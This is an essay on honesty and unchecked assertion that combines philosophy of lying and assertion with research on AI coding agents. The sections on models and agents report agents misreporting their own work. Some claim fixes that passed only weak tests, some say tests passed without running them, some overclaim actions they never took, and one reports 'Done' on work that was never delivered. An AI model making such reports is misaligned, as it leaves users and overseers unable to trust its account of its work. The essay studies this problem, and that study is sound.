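# Judging the honesty of AI systems by unchecked assertion rather than by falsehood

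## Honest mistakes, lies and statements made without checking

People usually judge a speaker's honesty by whether the statement was false or whether the speaker believed it. A third approach is to consider whether the speaker looked into the matter as far as the claim called for before making it. An unchecked assertion is a claim that the speaker presents as established but has never checked. It may be true or false, and the speaker may sincerely believe it, so neither of the usual tests reliably identifies it. Philosophers argue about such statements, and courts have rules for them. They have also become a practical problem in computing, because AI systems now write reports on their own work, and people act on those reports without redoing the work.

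### Five speakers

An example from software is enough to separate the cases. Programmers write tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare what it does with what it should do. Suppose that a programmer, or an AI system doing a programmer's job, changes some code and tells a colleague: "the tests pass." The colleague takes this to mean that the code works, and the example counts the statement as false whenever the code does not. (Read literally, the sentence would be true of broken code so long as the tests were bad enough to miss the fault, which is not what the colleague wants to know.)

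Five different people might say it.

The **misled tester** ran the tests and saw them pass, but one test is faulty and the code is broken. Her statement is an unlucky falsehood, which is a false statement by someone who checked properly. In ordinary language, it is an honest mistake.

The **lucky guesser** made a small change, felt sure of it and reported a pass without running anything. The code works, so his statement is true, but only by luck, since he had not checked and could as easily have been wrong.

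The **wrong guesser** behaved in exactly the same way, except that her code is broken.

The **liar** ran the tests, watched them fail and said that they had passed.

The **failed liar** also meant to lie. He had seen a failure notice, did not realise it was for an older version of the code, and reported that the code had passed, believing this was false. The current code works, so his report was true by accident.

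Whether someone who tries to lie but says something true has lied depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives as the traditional account that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The statement need not be false. The entry's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner of the Spanish Fascists tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but they find him in the cemetery. On the traditional account, the prisoner lied. The Oxford English Dictionary's definition, which the entry rejects as too narrow, requires a false statement. Some philosophers agree that a lie must be false, and they would say the prisoner only tried to lie. From here on, "lie"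 has the traditional sense, which is more useful here because it separates what the speaker believes from what is true.

| Speaker | Was the statement false? | Did the speaker believe it? | Had the speaker checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled tester | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky guesser | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong guesser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failed liar | No | No | No |

Someone who judges by whether a statement is false will blame the misled tester, the wrong guesser and the liar, while someone who judges by whether the speaker believed it will blame only the liar and the failed liar. Someone who judges by whether the speaker checked will blame both guessers and the failed liar. The three standards give different verdicts, and every speaker is blamed under at least one of them.

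The two guessers did the same thing and differ only in the falsity column. Philosophers have long disputed whether that kind of luck should affect how we judge people. The liar is a harder case for anyone who favours checking, because he did check. A standard based only on whether the speaker had run the tests would wrongly clear him. The standard must also take into account either what the speaker believed or whether the check came out as the speaker reported.

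### Models, agents and transcripts

Any of the five speakers could be a machine, though it is less obvious how to fill in the belief column for one.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by writing a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. On its own it can only produce text, and it can write "the tests pass" when no tests exist.

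An agent is a language model with a task and a set of tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run the tests. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. This repeats until the model writes a final message to the user. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 20,574 sessions, from 1,639 software projects, in which agents edited files and ran commands between messages from real developers.

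A transcript is the record of one such run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) captured every tool call, result and message for their study of agents' reports, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. A complete transcript shows whether the agent ran the tests, because it would contain the command and its output.

So a transcript can fill in the last column of the table. It helps much less with the middle one, because it records what the agent did and wrote but not what went on inside the model. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes (the belief column) and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods (the falsity column). They thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to the models of the time, and they preferred to build standards on truth. But they argued that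 penalising a false statement would be unfair if all the information pointed towards its being true when the system made it, which is the misled tester's defence.

### The speakers in practice

Misled testers are easy to find among coding agents. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair task in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Programs often hold their output briefly and send it in batches, and a "flush" instruction makes them send it at once. One of Django's output objects ignored this instruction, and the agent had to fix it. The official test writes some text, gives the flush instruction, writes again, and then checks whether any flush reached the underlying output. In two separate runs, agents built on a Qwen model added a flush to every write but left the flush instruction itself broken. The test passed because the writes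 had produced a flush, and both runs ended with the agent claiming a fix. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and gave the instruction by itself, no flush reached the underlying output.

Cases like this are fairly common. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents programming requests and graded the results with tests the agents could not see. They then sampled 300 submissions, from five models, that had failed these hidden tests. The agents had run tests of some kind before submitting in 99.7 per cent of the sample, and the last run had passed in 78.0 per cent, so very few of them had simply guessed.

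They may not all have been merely unlucky. In at least 43 of the 300 cases, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure. The passing runs may also have been weak evidence that the work was correct, since the last run had passed in 73.0 per cent of the submissions that the hidden tests accepted, slightly less often than among the failures. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software features over several stages, provides similar evidence. The work satisfied the hidden tests 52.7 per cent of the time when the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, and 45.2 per cent of the time when they failed. Whether relying on such a test is enough for an agent to count as the misled tester depends on what counts as checking.

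The second of those *FeatureArc* figures also makes the failed liar a little less far-fetched. Tests quite often fail on good code. An agent that saw such a failure, believed it and still reported success would be in the failed liar's position, except that it would have run the tests.

Some agents report that tests passed without running any, but they seem to be uncommon in small programming tasks. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared the final messages of fourteen agent configurations with their command logs, over eighteen runs each. He counted runs with any of three faults: claiming that tests passed without having run any, never mentioning a destructive command, and making edits but reporting almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI had at least one of these faults in five of its eighteen runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two,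 while most configurations had none. Because these counts combine all three faults, the number of runs with unchecked test claims could be lower but not higher. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which covered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent had run the test suite before its final message in all 288 steps. Running tests takes little effort, whereas reading through a long set of files is tedious, and Smyth and colleagues found that agents skipped part of that work far more often.

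The lucky guesser is the hardest of the five to observe, because nobody complains about him. Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their own work in 22.58 per cent of 16,118 episodes in which agent and developer were misaligned, and they describe the pattern as agents claiming that partial or unverified work was complete. But they counted an episode only when the developer objected, and a developer whose code works has little reason to object. Any method that starts from complaints or broken software will miss almost all unchecked claims that happen to be true.

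Sampling reports at random avoids this. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 sampled reports with the records of the work that preceded them and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24 per cent. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, and they note that a gap in support does not prove a claim false. The absence of a test was not enough to mark a claim as unfaithful, so the figure may leave out some claims made without checking.

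### "The code works" and "I ran the tests"

Someone who says "the tests pass" claims that the code works and, in most settings, also implies that they ran the tests and saw them pass.

An unchecked claim about the world may still be true, as the lucky guesser's was, but luck cannot make a claim about one's own work true. "I ran the tests" is false whenever the speaker did not run them, however good the code turns out to be. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a final report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying this definition does not require judging what the agent intended or whether the delivered work was any good.

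Stating the claim about one's own work in full also deals with the awkward row in the table. "I ran the tests on this code and saw them pass" is true of the misled tester and false of the other four, including the liar, who ran the tests and saw them fail. This is close to how most people would want to judge the five cases.

An unchecked statement misrepresents the checking only if the speaker has claimed to have checked. "The tests pass" normally conveys that claim, "the code works" conveys it less clearly, and "this should work now" perhaps doesn't convey it at all. Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that claims about results cause far more of the visible trouble. They classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 overstated what the work had achieved, while only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken,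 or when. Part of that imbalance may come from how they found the cases, since users can see broken software but usually can't see a skipped step.

Real reports also mix the two kinds. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user was waiting for never arrived. The agent had done the work it reported, but it also told the user that the change had been delivered without establishing that it had.

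Failing to check could be a fault of honesty or only a fault of care. Both guessers believed what they said and did not want to mislead anyone, so on the traditional definition neither of them lied. A defender would call them only careless. A critic would reply that they presented a guess as a result, and that a colleague who had known this would have run the tests herself. The answer depends largely on whether their statements included a claim to have checked or the colleague only inferred one.

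The other question is whether a missing check is easier to prove than an intention to deceive. It looks easier with a coding agent, since anyone with the transcript can search it for the command that would have run the check. But this works only where checking leaves a trace, and a language model that answers a factual question from memory runs no command. Even a complete record is less useful if nearly every agent that got the work wrong had run some test beforehand, as in Cuadron and Gupta's sample.

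## Why a speaker can be at fault for a statement that turns out true

The lucky guesser told his colleague that the tests passed, and the code did work, so she lost nothing by relying on him. Several philosophers have still held that a speaker in his position does something wrong, and at least one thought it just as wrong as if the code had been broken. They disagree about what kind of wrong it is, and on some of their accounts it has little to do with honesty.

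### Augustine on rash speakers

In *De Mendacio* (c. 395; published in English in the *Nicene and Post-Nicene Fathers* series, 1887), Augustine of Hippo argues that we should judge whether someone lied by what was in his mind, not by whether his words were true. By that test, a speaker who tries to lie but happens to say something true has still lied, because he said something other than what he had in mind, while a sincere speaker who is mistaken has not.

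Augustine holds that a sincere speaker can be at fault even if what he believes is true. He distinguishes believing something from "opining" it. A believer can be aware that he does not know the thing he believes, whereas someone who opines thinks he knows when he doesn't. Neither lies when he speaks his mind, but the believer may be at fault if he believes what he ought not to, and the opiner because he takes himself to know. The fault, which Augustine calls rashness, is treating an unknown thing as a known one.

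So the lucky guesser is rash, and the truth of what he said does not help him.

Augustine also considers a speaker who tells the truth while thinking it false, and whose listener believes him. The attempt to deceive fails, because the listener ends up with a true belief about the matter. But Augustine adds in passing that the speaker has still deceived the listener in one respect, since the listener supposes that the speaker knows or thinks what he says. Similarly, the lucky guesser's colleague has a true belief about the code, but she wrongly supposes that he has seen a result.

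Augustine does not extend the remark to rash speakers. He says that people who only want others to believe what they themselves believe may be guilty of rashness, but they are not lying. Counting an unchecked assertion as dishonest therefore requires a further argument.

### Clifford's accusers

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants on board. The owner suspects that the ship is not seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has come through many storms, puts his trust in Providence, and talks himself into a sincere belief that it is safe. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship completes this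 voyage and many more safely. He says the owner is just as guilty but has not been found out.

Clifford's other case is about speech. A rumour spreads on an island that the followers of a certain religion are using unfair means, even stealing children, to get their doctrines taught. Some islanders form a society, publish grave charges against individual citizens and do what they can to damage their careers. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the accusers could easily have discovered this by inquiring fairly. The accusers had sincerely believed every charge, but their neighbours stop regarding them as honourable, which is a more serious criticism than poor judgement.

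Clifford again changes the ending, so that a still more careful investigation shows the accused were guilty after all. The accusers say that they were right and that people should believe them next time. Clifford replies that people might, but that this would not make the accusers honourable.

He argues that an action is right or wrong when a person does it, and nothing that happens later can change that. The accusers did the same things in both versions of the story up to the moment of publication, so if they were guilty in one, they were guilty in both. Their guilt depends on how they came by their belief, which was through prejudice and passion.

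Not everyone accepts the first step. Philosophers call it "moral luck" when we seem to judge people by things outside their control. Thomas Nagel's essay "Moral Luck" (1979) describes a driver who has neglected to get his brakes checked. If he hits a child who runs into the road, he will blame himself far more than if the road had stayed empty, although his negligence is the same either way. Nagel thought that we do judge people like this, and that it conflicts with our conviction that they are answerable only for what they control.

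The two guessers differ only in luck, like Nagel's driver in the case where he hits a child and the case where no child is in the road. If the wrong guesser's colleague releases the broken code to customers, the wrong guesser has far more to apologise for and put right. Clifford could accept this, because what a person owes others afterwards may depend on how things turned out even if how badly she behaved does not. His view is also easier to defend for honesty than for the case of the drowned passengers. When we ask whether a speaker is honest, we largely want to know how far to rely on the next thing he tells us, and one lucky guess is very poor evidence of that. Judging by the outcome ignores this, as the accusers do when they demand to be believed next time because they turned out to be right.

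Clifford also argues from habit. He thinks that every time people believe something for bad reasons, they become a little more credulous, and others become more careless about what they tell them. He offers no evidence for this, and it would not support his verdict anyway, because a single lucky guess can hardly do much damage to anyone's habits.

Clifford's general conclusion, that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence, is also stronger than necessary for judging assertions. He considers the objection that the accusers' belief was blameless and only their public attack was wrong, because they could have kept believing the charges and still investigated them before publishing. Clifford agrees that people must investigate before they act, however sure they feel, but argues that this is not enough, since someone who is already convinced cannot investigate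 fairly. The duty to investigate before acting is enough for judging assertions, because people usually have some control over whether they publish a belief, even though they may have little control over whether they hold it.

A more serious difficulty with Clifford's examples is that neither involves someone who never had a doubt and honestly thought the matter was settled. The shipowner stifled his doubts, and Clifford insists that each of the accusers, had he examined his conscience, would have known that he had no right to his belief. In the second half of the essay, on when to trust testimony, Clifford is gentler on people who honestly believe what they say. He writes that a liar's moral character is to blame, whereas someone who unknowingly says something untrue is only ignorant or mistaken, and the fault lies in his knowledge or judgement. By that scheme, a careless witness can be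 completely truthful. It is then hard to see why the accusers should lose their honour, unless it is because of their buried doubts.

### Not caring, and not taking care

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars from bullshitters. A liar has to keep track of the truth, or what he takes to be the truth, to lead others away from it. A bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose, such as making a good impression, and has no doubts to hide because he does not care whether his words are true. What he says may therefore happen to be true, as a review in Philosophy Now points out.

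One of Frankfurt's examples is very close to an unchecked assertion. Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein, had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein answered in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt allows that he may have been joking. But if he meant it, Frankfurt thinks, he was complaining that she had not even tried to describe the feeling correctly, not that she had described it wrongly. Most readers will side with Pascal, since nobody was going to rely on her remark. They might feel differently about someone who made no effort to be right about whether a bridge was safe.

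Frankfurt thinks the bullshitter deceives people about what he is doing, though not necessarily about the facts. They assume he is trying to describe how things are, and he isn't. He deceives them in this way even if his statement is true, so Frankfurt, unlike Augustine, can call some unchecked truths deceptive.

It covers only some of them. The lucky guesser cared whether his code worked and felt sure that it did. And a publicist might look up every figure in a press release while not caring in the least about the truth, because she expects journalists to check. Not caring and not checking often go together, but either can occur without the other. Indifference is also a state of mind, and so it is about as hard to prove as an intention to deceive. (Writers who apply Frankfurt's idea to language models have the further problem of saying what indifference would be in a machine.)

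Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), treats the guesser's fault as separate from insincerity. He thinks that truthful people have two virtues, sincerity and accuracy. Sincerity is saying what one believes. Accuracy is taking the trouble to believe what is true, which includes putting effort into finding out and resisting wishful thinking. Accuracy in this sense does not guarantee being right, and someone who lacks it will sometimes be right by luck. Williams holds that we need both virtues because we depend on other people for information that we can't get ourselves. A lookout who reports that the road is clear without having looked is no use to the people behind her, even if she sincerely believes it.

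By this account, the lucky guesser and the shipowner are both sincere but lack accuracy, in the shipowner's case because of wishful thinking. They are dishonest if "honesty" means all of what Williams calls truthfulness, but not if it means sincerity alone. Ordinary usage does not settle which meaning is right, though someone who never lied but also never checked anything would be an odd model of honesty.

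### Rules for making a statement

Philosophers of language have asked the narrower question of when it is proper to make a flat assertion, meaning a statement without an "I think" or a "probably". Many compare assertion to a game. Just as the rules of chess make it chess, some rule might make a statement an assertion rather than a guess or a guarantee. Such a rule is distinct from morality and good sense. As Turri points out in *The test of truth* (2013), a threat of torture would be an excellent reason to move a rook diagonally, but it would not make the move legal.

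Timothy Williamson's rule is that people should assert only what they know. The best argument for it is that it explains a lot of ordinary behaviour, and Turri lists several examples. People ask the time by saying "Do you know what time it is?" "Sorry, I don't know" is an acceptable answer to nearly any question, including questions that have nothing to do with the person answering. When someone makes a statement, it is fair to ask "How do you know?", and saying "You don't know that!" is a way of denying her right to make it. "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds contradictory, although both halves could easily be true.

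Williamson gives the example of a lottery ticket. The draw for a very large lottery has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. A friend tells you flatly, "Your ticket did not win." He is right, but he has no inside information and is going only by the odds. You would still be entitled to resent this when you found out, however large the lottery was. The example is a problem for anyone who thinks high probability is enough for an assertion. It also suggests why checking is a better test than confidence. The friend's odds would have been the same if your ticket had won, so nothing he did could have shown him he was wrong.

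The knowledge rule is hardest to defend when a speaker has excellent evidence but turns out to be mistaken. Nobody can know something false, so the misled tester broke the rule when she reported what she had just seen on her screen.

In 2005, Matthew Weiner proposed that one should assert only what is true. His best cases are predictions. An experienced naval captain, going by his feel for the situation, says that the enemy will attack at nightfall. He does not know this, but if the attack comes, nobody thinks he should have kept quiet. Weiner explains the lottery ticket differently from Williamson. In Weiner's view, someone who flatly says that your ticket lost gives you the impression that he has seen the result, and you resent that impression rather than the statement. Lucky guesses are awkward for Weiner, because a wild guess that turns out true complies with his rule.

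Jennifer Lackey (2007) argued that a speaker asserts a statement properly only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it partly for that reason. The statement need not be true, and she need not believe it. Lackey's example is a teacher whose religious faith leads her to reject evolution. The teacher recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks she should not impose her faith on her pupils, so she tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this and so does not know it, but it seems the right thing for a teacher to say. On Lackey's account her assertion is proper, even though it is insincere and counts as a lie on the traditional definition.

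The lottery case is a problem for Lackey's rule, because it seems reasonable to believe that a given ticket among ten million has lost. A defender of the rule has to deny this, accept that the friend's statement was proper, or find another explanation for your resentment, as Weiner did.

Some philosophers ask only that speakers believe what they say. With that rule added, the verdicts are as follows.

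| One should assert only what ... | Lucky truth | Unlucky falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| one knows | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| is true | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
| it is reasonable for one to believe | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
| one believes | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |

(The table assumes that the lucky speaker sincerely believes the statement but has no good grounds for it.)

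The verdicts on the unlucky falsehood look harsh in the top two rows. Defenders of those rules reply that the misled tester broke the rule but has a complete excuse. They distinguish keeping a rule from doing what anyone could reasonably do to keep it. A driver with a faulty speedometer, for example, can break the speed limit without deserving any blame. Critics, including Lackey, reject this distinction. They argue that if a speaker has done everything we could ask of her, there is no reason to insist that she broke a rule.

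The same division also lets a defender of the truth rule account for the lucky guesser, who has kept the rule but still deserves criticism because he had no good reason to think he was keeping it. He is like a driver who never looks at the speedometer and happens to be under the limit.

Given these replies, the first three rules differ much less than the table suggests. Who broke the rule depends on which of them is correct, but under all three the guesser deserves blame and the misled tester does not. The guesser escapes blame only under the rule that requires nothing beyond belief. Someone judging a speaker's honesty is interested in blame, so for that purpose it may not matter much which of the three rules is correct.

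### What people say about such cases

Philosophers usually defend these rules by reporting what sounds right to them. John Turri and Markus Kneer instead asked members of the public and got conflicting answers.

Turri recruited 66 people in the United States to read about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory. The inventory is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a certain Rolex, and the inventory lists it. Half of the readers learned that the inventory was right about the Rolex, and half learned that it was wrong. They then had to say whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. Only 3 per cent said that she should not when the inventory was right, compared with 80 per cent when it was wrong, although her evidence was equally good in both cases.

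*The norm of assertion* (Kneer, 2018) used other stories, and asked some readers whether the speaker "should" make the statement and others whether it was appropriate or permitted. In one story, read by 337 people, June looks at a station clock and tells a friend the time. In one version, the clock has stopped and is more than an hour off. In another story, Bob says that his friend Jill drives an American car, not knowing that she has recently switched to a German one. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) tested the car story on 495 people in those countries, in their own languages. In every case the statement was false and the speaker had good reason to believe it.

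| Study | Story | Question | Readers who approved of the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri (2013) | Watch inventory | Should she say it? | About 20% |
| Kneer (2018) | Stopped clock | Should she say it? | 65% |
| Kneer (2018) | Stopped clock | Is it appropriate or permitted? | 85% |
| Kneer (2018) | Friend's car | Should he say it? | 65% |
| Kneer (2018) | Friend's car | Is it appropriate? | 90% |
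| Kneer (2021) | Friend's car | Should he say it? | United States 80%, Germany 75%, Japan 83% |

The word "should" explains part of the gap. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, found that most people take the question of what someone "should say" to be about what would be in that person's interest. When they tried to prevent this reading, participants overwhelmingly accepted false statements that the speaker had good reason to believe. One of Turri's own results seems to support them. He had 116 people choose Maria's answer from seven options, ranging from "definitely" having the watch to "definitely" not having it. When the inventory was wrong, the most common choice was that she probably had one, but a surprising number had her deny owning it, against the only evidence she had. Nobody in Maria's position could follow that advice, because it apparently relied on knowing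 that the inventory was wrong.

Turri has evidence against the idea that people were thinking about Maria's interests. If they were, they should object more to a false statement when more depends on it. He had a neighbour ask her out of idle curiosity, an insurance appraiser ask in order to value the collection, and a federal prosecutor ask during an investigation. In these cases 71, 65 and 74 per cent of people, respectively, said she should not claim to have the watch, a difference small enough to be chance. In two further experiments, reported in *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), people rated a statement's truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly, and truth best predicted whether they thought the speaker should make it. The wording can't be the whole explanation anyway, because Kneer's 2021 study asked what Bob "should" say and most people still approved.

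Reuter and Brössel (2018) argued in *No Knowledge Required* that justified belief is enough for a proper assertion. According to Turri, they attributed his result to a sentence telling readers that Maria's inventory was imperfect, and reported that most people approved of her false statement once that sentence was removed. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri tested this with 210 people, using his original story with and without the sentence. The sentence made no difference. About 19 per cent approved when the statement was false and 93 per cent when it was true.

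Whether a well-supported falsehood is improper remains disputed, though the results from three countries and from Marsili and Wiegmann's clearer questions favour the view that it is not. There is much less disagreement about blame. Turri told some readers about Robert, who tells his dinner guests that there is a rare coin in his library, unaware that a thief has just taken it. Although they agreed that his statement was false, 96 per cent said that nobody should criticise him for it, and only 46 per cent said that it was incorrect in any sense. Other readers heard about Doreen, whose faulty speedometer has her driving at 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone. The figures were almost identical, at 97 and 49 per cent, even though Doreen plainly broke a rule. Turri concludes that people often say that no rule was broken when they only mean that the person has a good excuse, and that they are doing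 this with Robert.

Similar figures cannot prove that people reason the same way in both cases. But they do show that people saying "he did nothing wrong" is weak evidence that the speaker kept the rule, which is what a defender of the excuse reply needs to establish.

People are much less forgiving when a speaker has no grounds for a statement, even if he believes it. In another of Kneer's experiments, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he tells her flatly that it leaves from gate 24. Some readers learned that he had found the gate on the departures screen, and 93 per cent of them approved of his statement. Others learned that he could not find the flight, had a hunch that it was gate 24 and came to believe it. Only 16 per cent of them approved, although 85 per cent accepted that he believed what he said. When Kneer repeated this with 596 people,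 approval of the statement based on a hunch was 12 per cent in the United States, 7 per cent in Germany and 2 per cent in Japan.

The hunch story comes close to the lucky guesser's case, but readers never learn where the flight actually left from, and some may have assumed that Carlos was wrong. To test Clifford's claim, an experimenter would have to tell one group that the hunch was right and another that it was wrong, and compare their judgments of him. The closest test in these studies is a version of June's story in which the stopped clock happens to show the correct time. Most readers denied that she knew the time, yet more than 90 per cent approved of her saying it. They accepted a statement that was true by luck, so long as she had done what people normally do to find out the time. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that they would judge Carlos by his hunch even if the gate turned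 out to be correct.

A related dispute is whether someone who tries to lie but accidentally tells the truth has still lied. Angelo and John Turri reported three experiments in 2015 which suggested that most people count only false statements as lies. Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann replied the following year, in *Lying despite telling the truth*, that this result came from how people had understood the questions. Their own experiments supported the traditional view that a true statement can be a lie. If they are right, ordinary speakers agree with Augustine about the liar. They still might not regard a guesser as dishonest, since a guesser believes what he says.

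### Carelessness or dishonesty

The main objection to treating an unchecked assertion as a failure of honesty is that the fault is negligence rather than dishonesty. Nobody calls a mechanic dishonest for forgetting to tighten a wheel. Similarly, the lucky guesser said what he believed, but his belief had too little basis in the code because he neglected to run some tests. Augustine, Williams and the second half of Clifford's essay all support this distinction.

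The usual reply is that a mechanic using a spanner is not telling anybody anything. Someone who makes a flat assertion presents himself as having grounds for it, and other people rely on that. Clifford himself says that a person who knows no chemistry may believe a chemist's account of how to make a substance, partly because she has reason to think the chemist has verified it. If he hasn't, the way he spoke has led her to misjudge him.

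On this view, the lucky guesser misrepresented what he knew when he said that the tests passed. He could have noticed this, because he knew he had not run them. If his colleague had asked how he knew they passed, he would have had to admit that he did not know, or lie. So his words did not match his mind, which is dishonest by the objection's own standard.

This is a good reply in some cases. Its strength depends on how much backing the sentence conveys, and one way to test that is to add a clause denying the backing. "The tests pass, but I haven't run them" is bewildering unless somebody else ran them. "It works, but I haven't tested it" is a little odd, though people do say it. "It should work, but I haven't tested it" is normal. The more natural the added clause sounds, the weaker the case for calling the speaker dishonest for leaving it out.

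The rules of assertion don't make it any clearer what backing a statement implies. "How do you know?" is a fair question if speakers ought to know what they assert, but it is nearly as fair if they only need good reasons. A programmer who has made the same kind of change a hundred times without trouble has some reason to say "it works", but it would be an overstatement to claim that her saying so implies she ran this particular test that day.

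The reply fails completely for a speaker who sincerely but wrongly thinks that no check is needed. Suppose that a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in an error message and tells her colleague that the program still works. She hasn't tested it, because it doesn't occur to her that correcting the spelling could break anything. Unknown to her, another program searches for the misspelt message and fails when it can't find it. She presented herself as knowing that the program worked, and she thought she did know. If her colleague had asked how she knew, she would have readily explained that she had only fixed some spelling. She was wrong about the program and about whether she knew it worked, but she concealed nothing. She fits Augustine's description of a person who thinks he knows what he doesn't, and Augustine was right that such a person is not a liar. We may think that she should have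 known better, but that would make her careless rather than a liar.

Clifford would ask whether she had any doubts. If she had felt uneasy and pushed the thought away, she would be in the shipowner's position, and it would be fair to say she was not being honest with her colleague. The law draws a somewhat similar line between recklessness and negligence. But a standard based on doubts favours people who never have any, so a conscientious programmer who ignores a slight worry is judged more harshly than one who has never worried about anything.

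After a spelling correction has broken her program once or twice, the programmer can no longer claim that the possibility never occurred to her. If she still says "it works" in the same tone, her confidence may be sincere, but she now has reason to know that it is less reliable than her colleague supposes. That makes it much harder to say that she has concealed nothing.

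## What counts as checking and when a speaker owes it

The programmer who corrected a misspelt error message and said the program worked was careless only if she should have tested it first, and people will disagree about whether she should have. To settle a case like hers, we need to know what a check is and how much checking a claim needs. Melchior (2019), in *Knowing and Checking*, offered a theory of checking, a subject he thought philosophers had neglected.

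### Methods that could have given another answer

Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, sums up the theory in three conditions. A person has checked that a claim is true if she used a method in order to find out whether it was true, the method was suitable, and it correctly indicated that the claim was true. Suitability depends mainly on what Melchior calls sensitivity. A sensitive method would not have indicated that the claim was true if the claim had been false.

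Tossing a coin fails this condition, and so does any method that gives the same answer whatever the facts are, which Melchior calls "monotonous". If a programmer saves her program's output and then writes a test that compares that same output with the saved copy, the test will pass however wrong the output is. Repeating an argument from the same premises has a similar defect, because the premises lead to the conclusion whether or not they are true. Nobody can check a source by consulting it again, or by consulting another that is wrong whenever the first is, such as a second copy of the same timetable.

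Melchior's third condition is unsuitable for judging speakers. He defines successful checking, and nobody can successfully check that broken code works, so by his definition the misled tester never checked that her code worked. Whether she had checked would then depend on luck, which a standard based on checking is supposed to exclude. His sensitivity condition is also hard to apply as it stands, since few real methods would catch every error. It is more useful to define checking as using a method that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

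Even then, the answer can depend on how we describe the method. The misled tester's whole set of tests might catch most faults, while the one faulty test could never have caught the fault in her case. Melchior goes by the method the person intended to use. She meant to run the whole set, so she counts as having checked, provided the set is generally good at catching faults. He also holds that people can check without knowing how good their method is. But someone who relies in good faith on a test that could never fail has not checked, even though she thinks she has. Whether to blame her depends on whether she should have noticed.

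### How much a check is worth

Checks differ in strength, and we can measure the difference by comparing how often a method gives a "yes" when the claim is true with how often it gives one when the claim is false:

strength = P(yes | claim true) / P(yes | claim false)

Here P means "the probability of" and the upright bar means "given that". Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. After a "yes", the odds that the claim is true equal the odds before the check multiplied by this ratio.

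Suppose that 95 per cent of a programmer's patches (small changes to a program) work, and that her tests pass every good patch and catch 90 per cent of the bad ones. A good patch is then 10 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass raises the odds that a patch works from 19:1 to 190:1.

Counting patches gives the same result. Out of 1,000 patches, the 950 good ones pass the tests, and 5 of the 50 bad ones also pass. If she says "it works" whenever the tests pass, she says it 955 times and is wrong 5 times, or about 0.5 per cent of the time. A colleague who says "it works" about all 1,000 without testing is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

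A test that always passes has a ratio of 1 / 1, so the odds are still 19 to 1 after the programmer runs it, no matter how long it took or how thorough it looked.

Real tests can come close to this. For the coding agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study, whose last test run passed slightly less often on good work than on bad, the ratio was about 0.94, so a pass told a reader nothing in the work's favour. (Perhaps agents go on working until something passes, which would make a final pass common for good and bad work alike.)

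Being very likely to be right is different from having checked. The friend who says that your lottery ticket lost uses a method with a ratio of 1, but he will be wrong far less often than the programmer who tests. If patches failed as rarely as lottery tickets win, testing each one would waste time, and a programmer could say "it works" without testing, as long as she didn't imply that she had.

### Claims that need no fresh check

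Melchior argues that sensitivity is necessary for checking but probably not for knowing, so people can know many things they have never checked. It would be odd to forbid them to assert those things.

A rule requiring a fresh check for every claim would also be impossible to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the difficulty for beliefs that we get from other people. To confirm that Alice is telling the truth, I may have to rely on Bill, and then on Carly to confirm that Bill is. Eventually I must reason in a circle or take somebody's word. And nobody has time to verify most of what they have heard about history or medicine.

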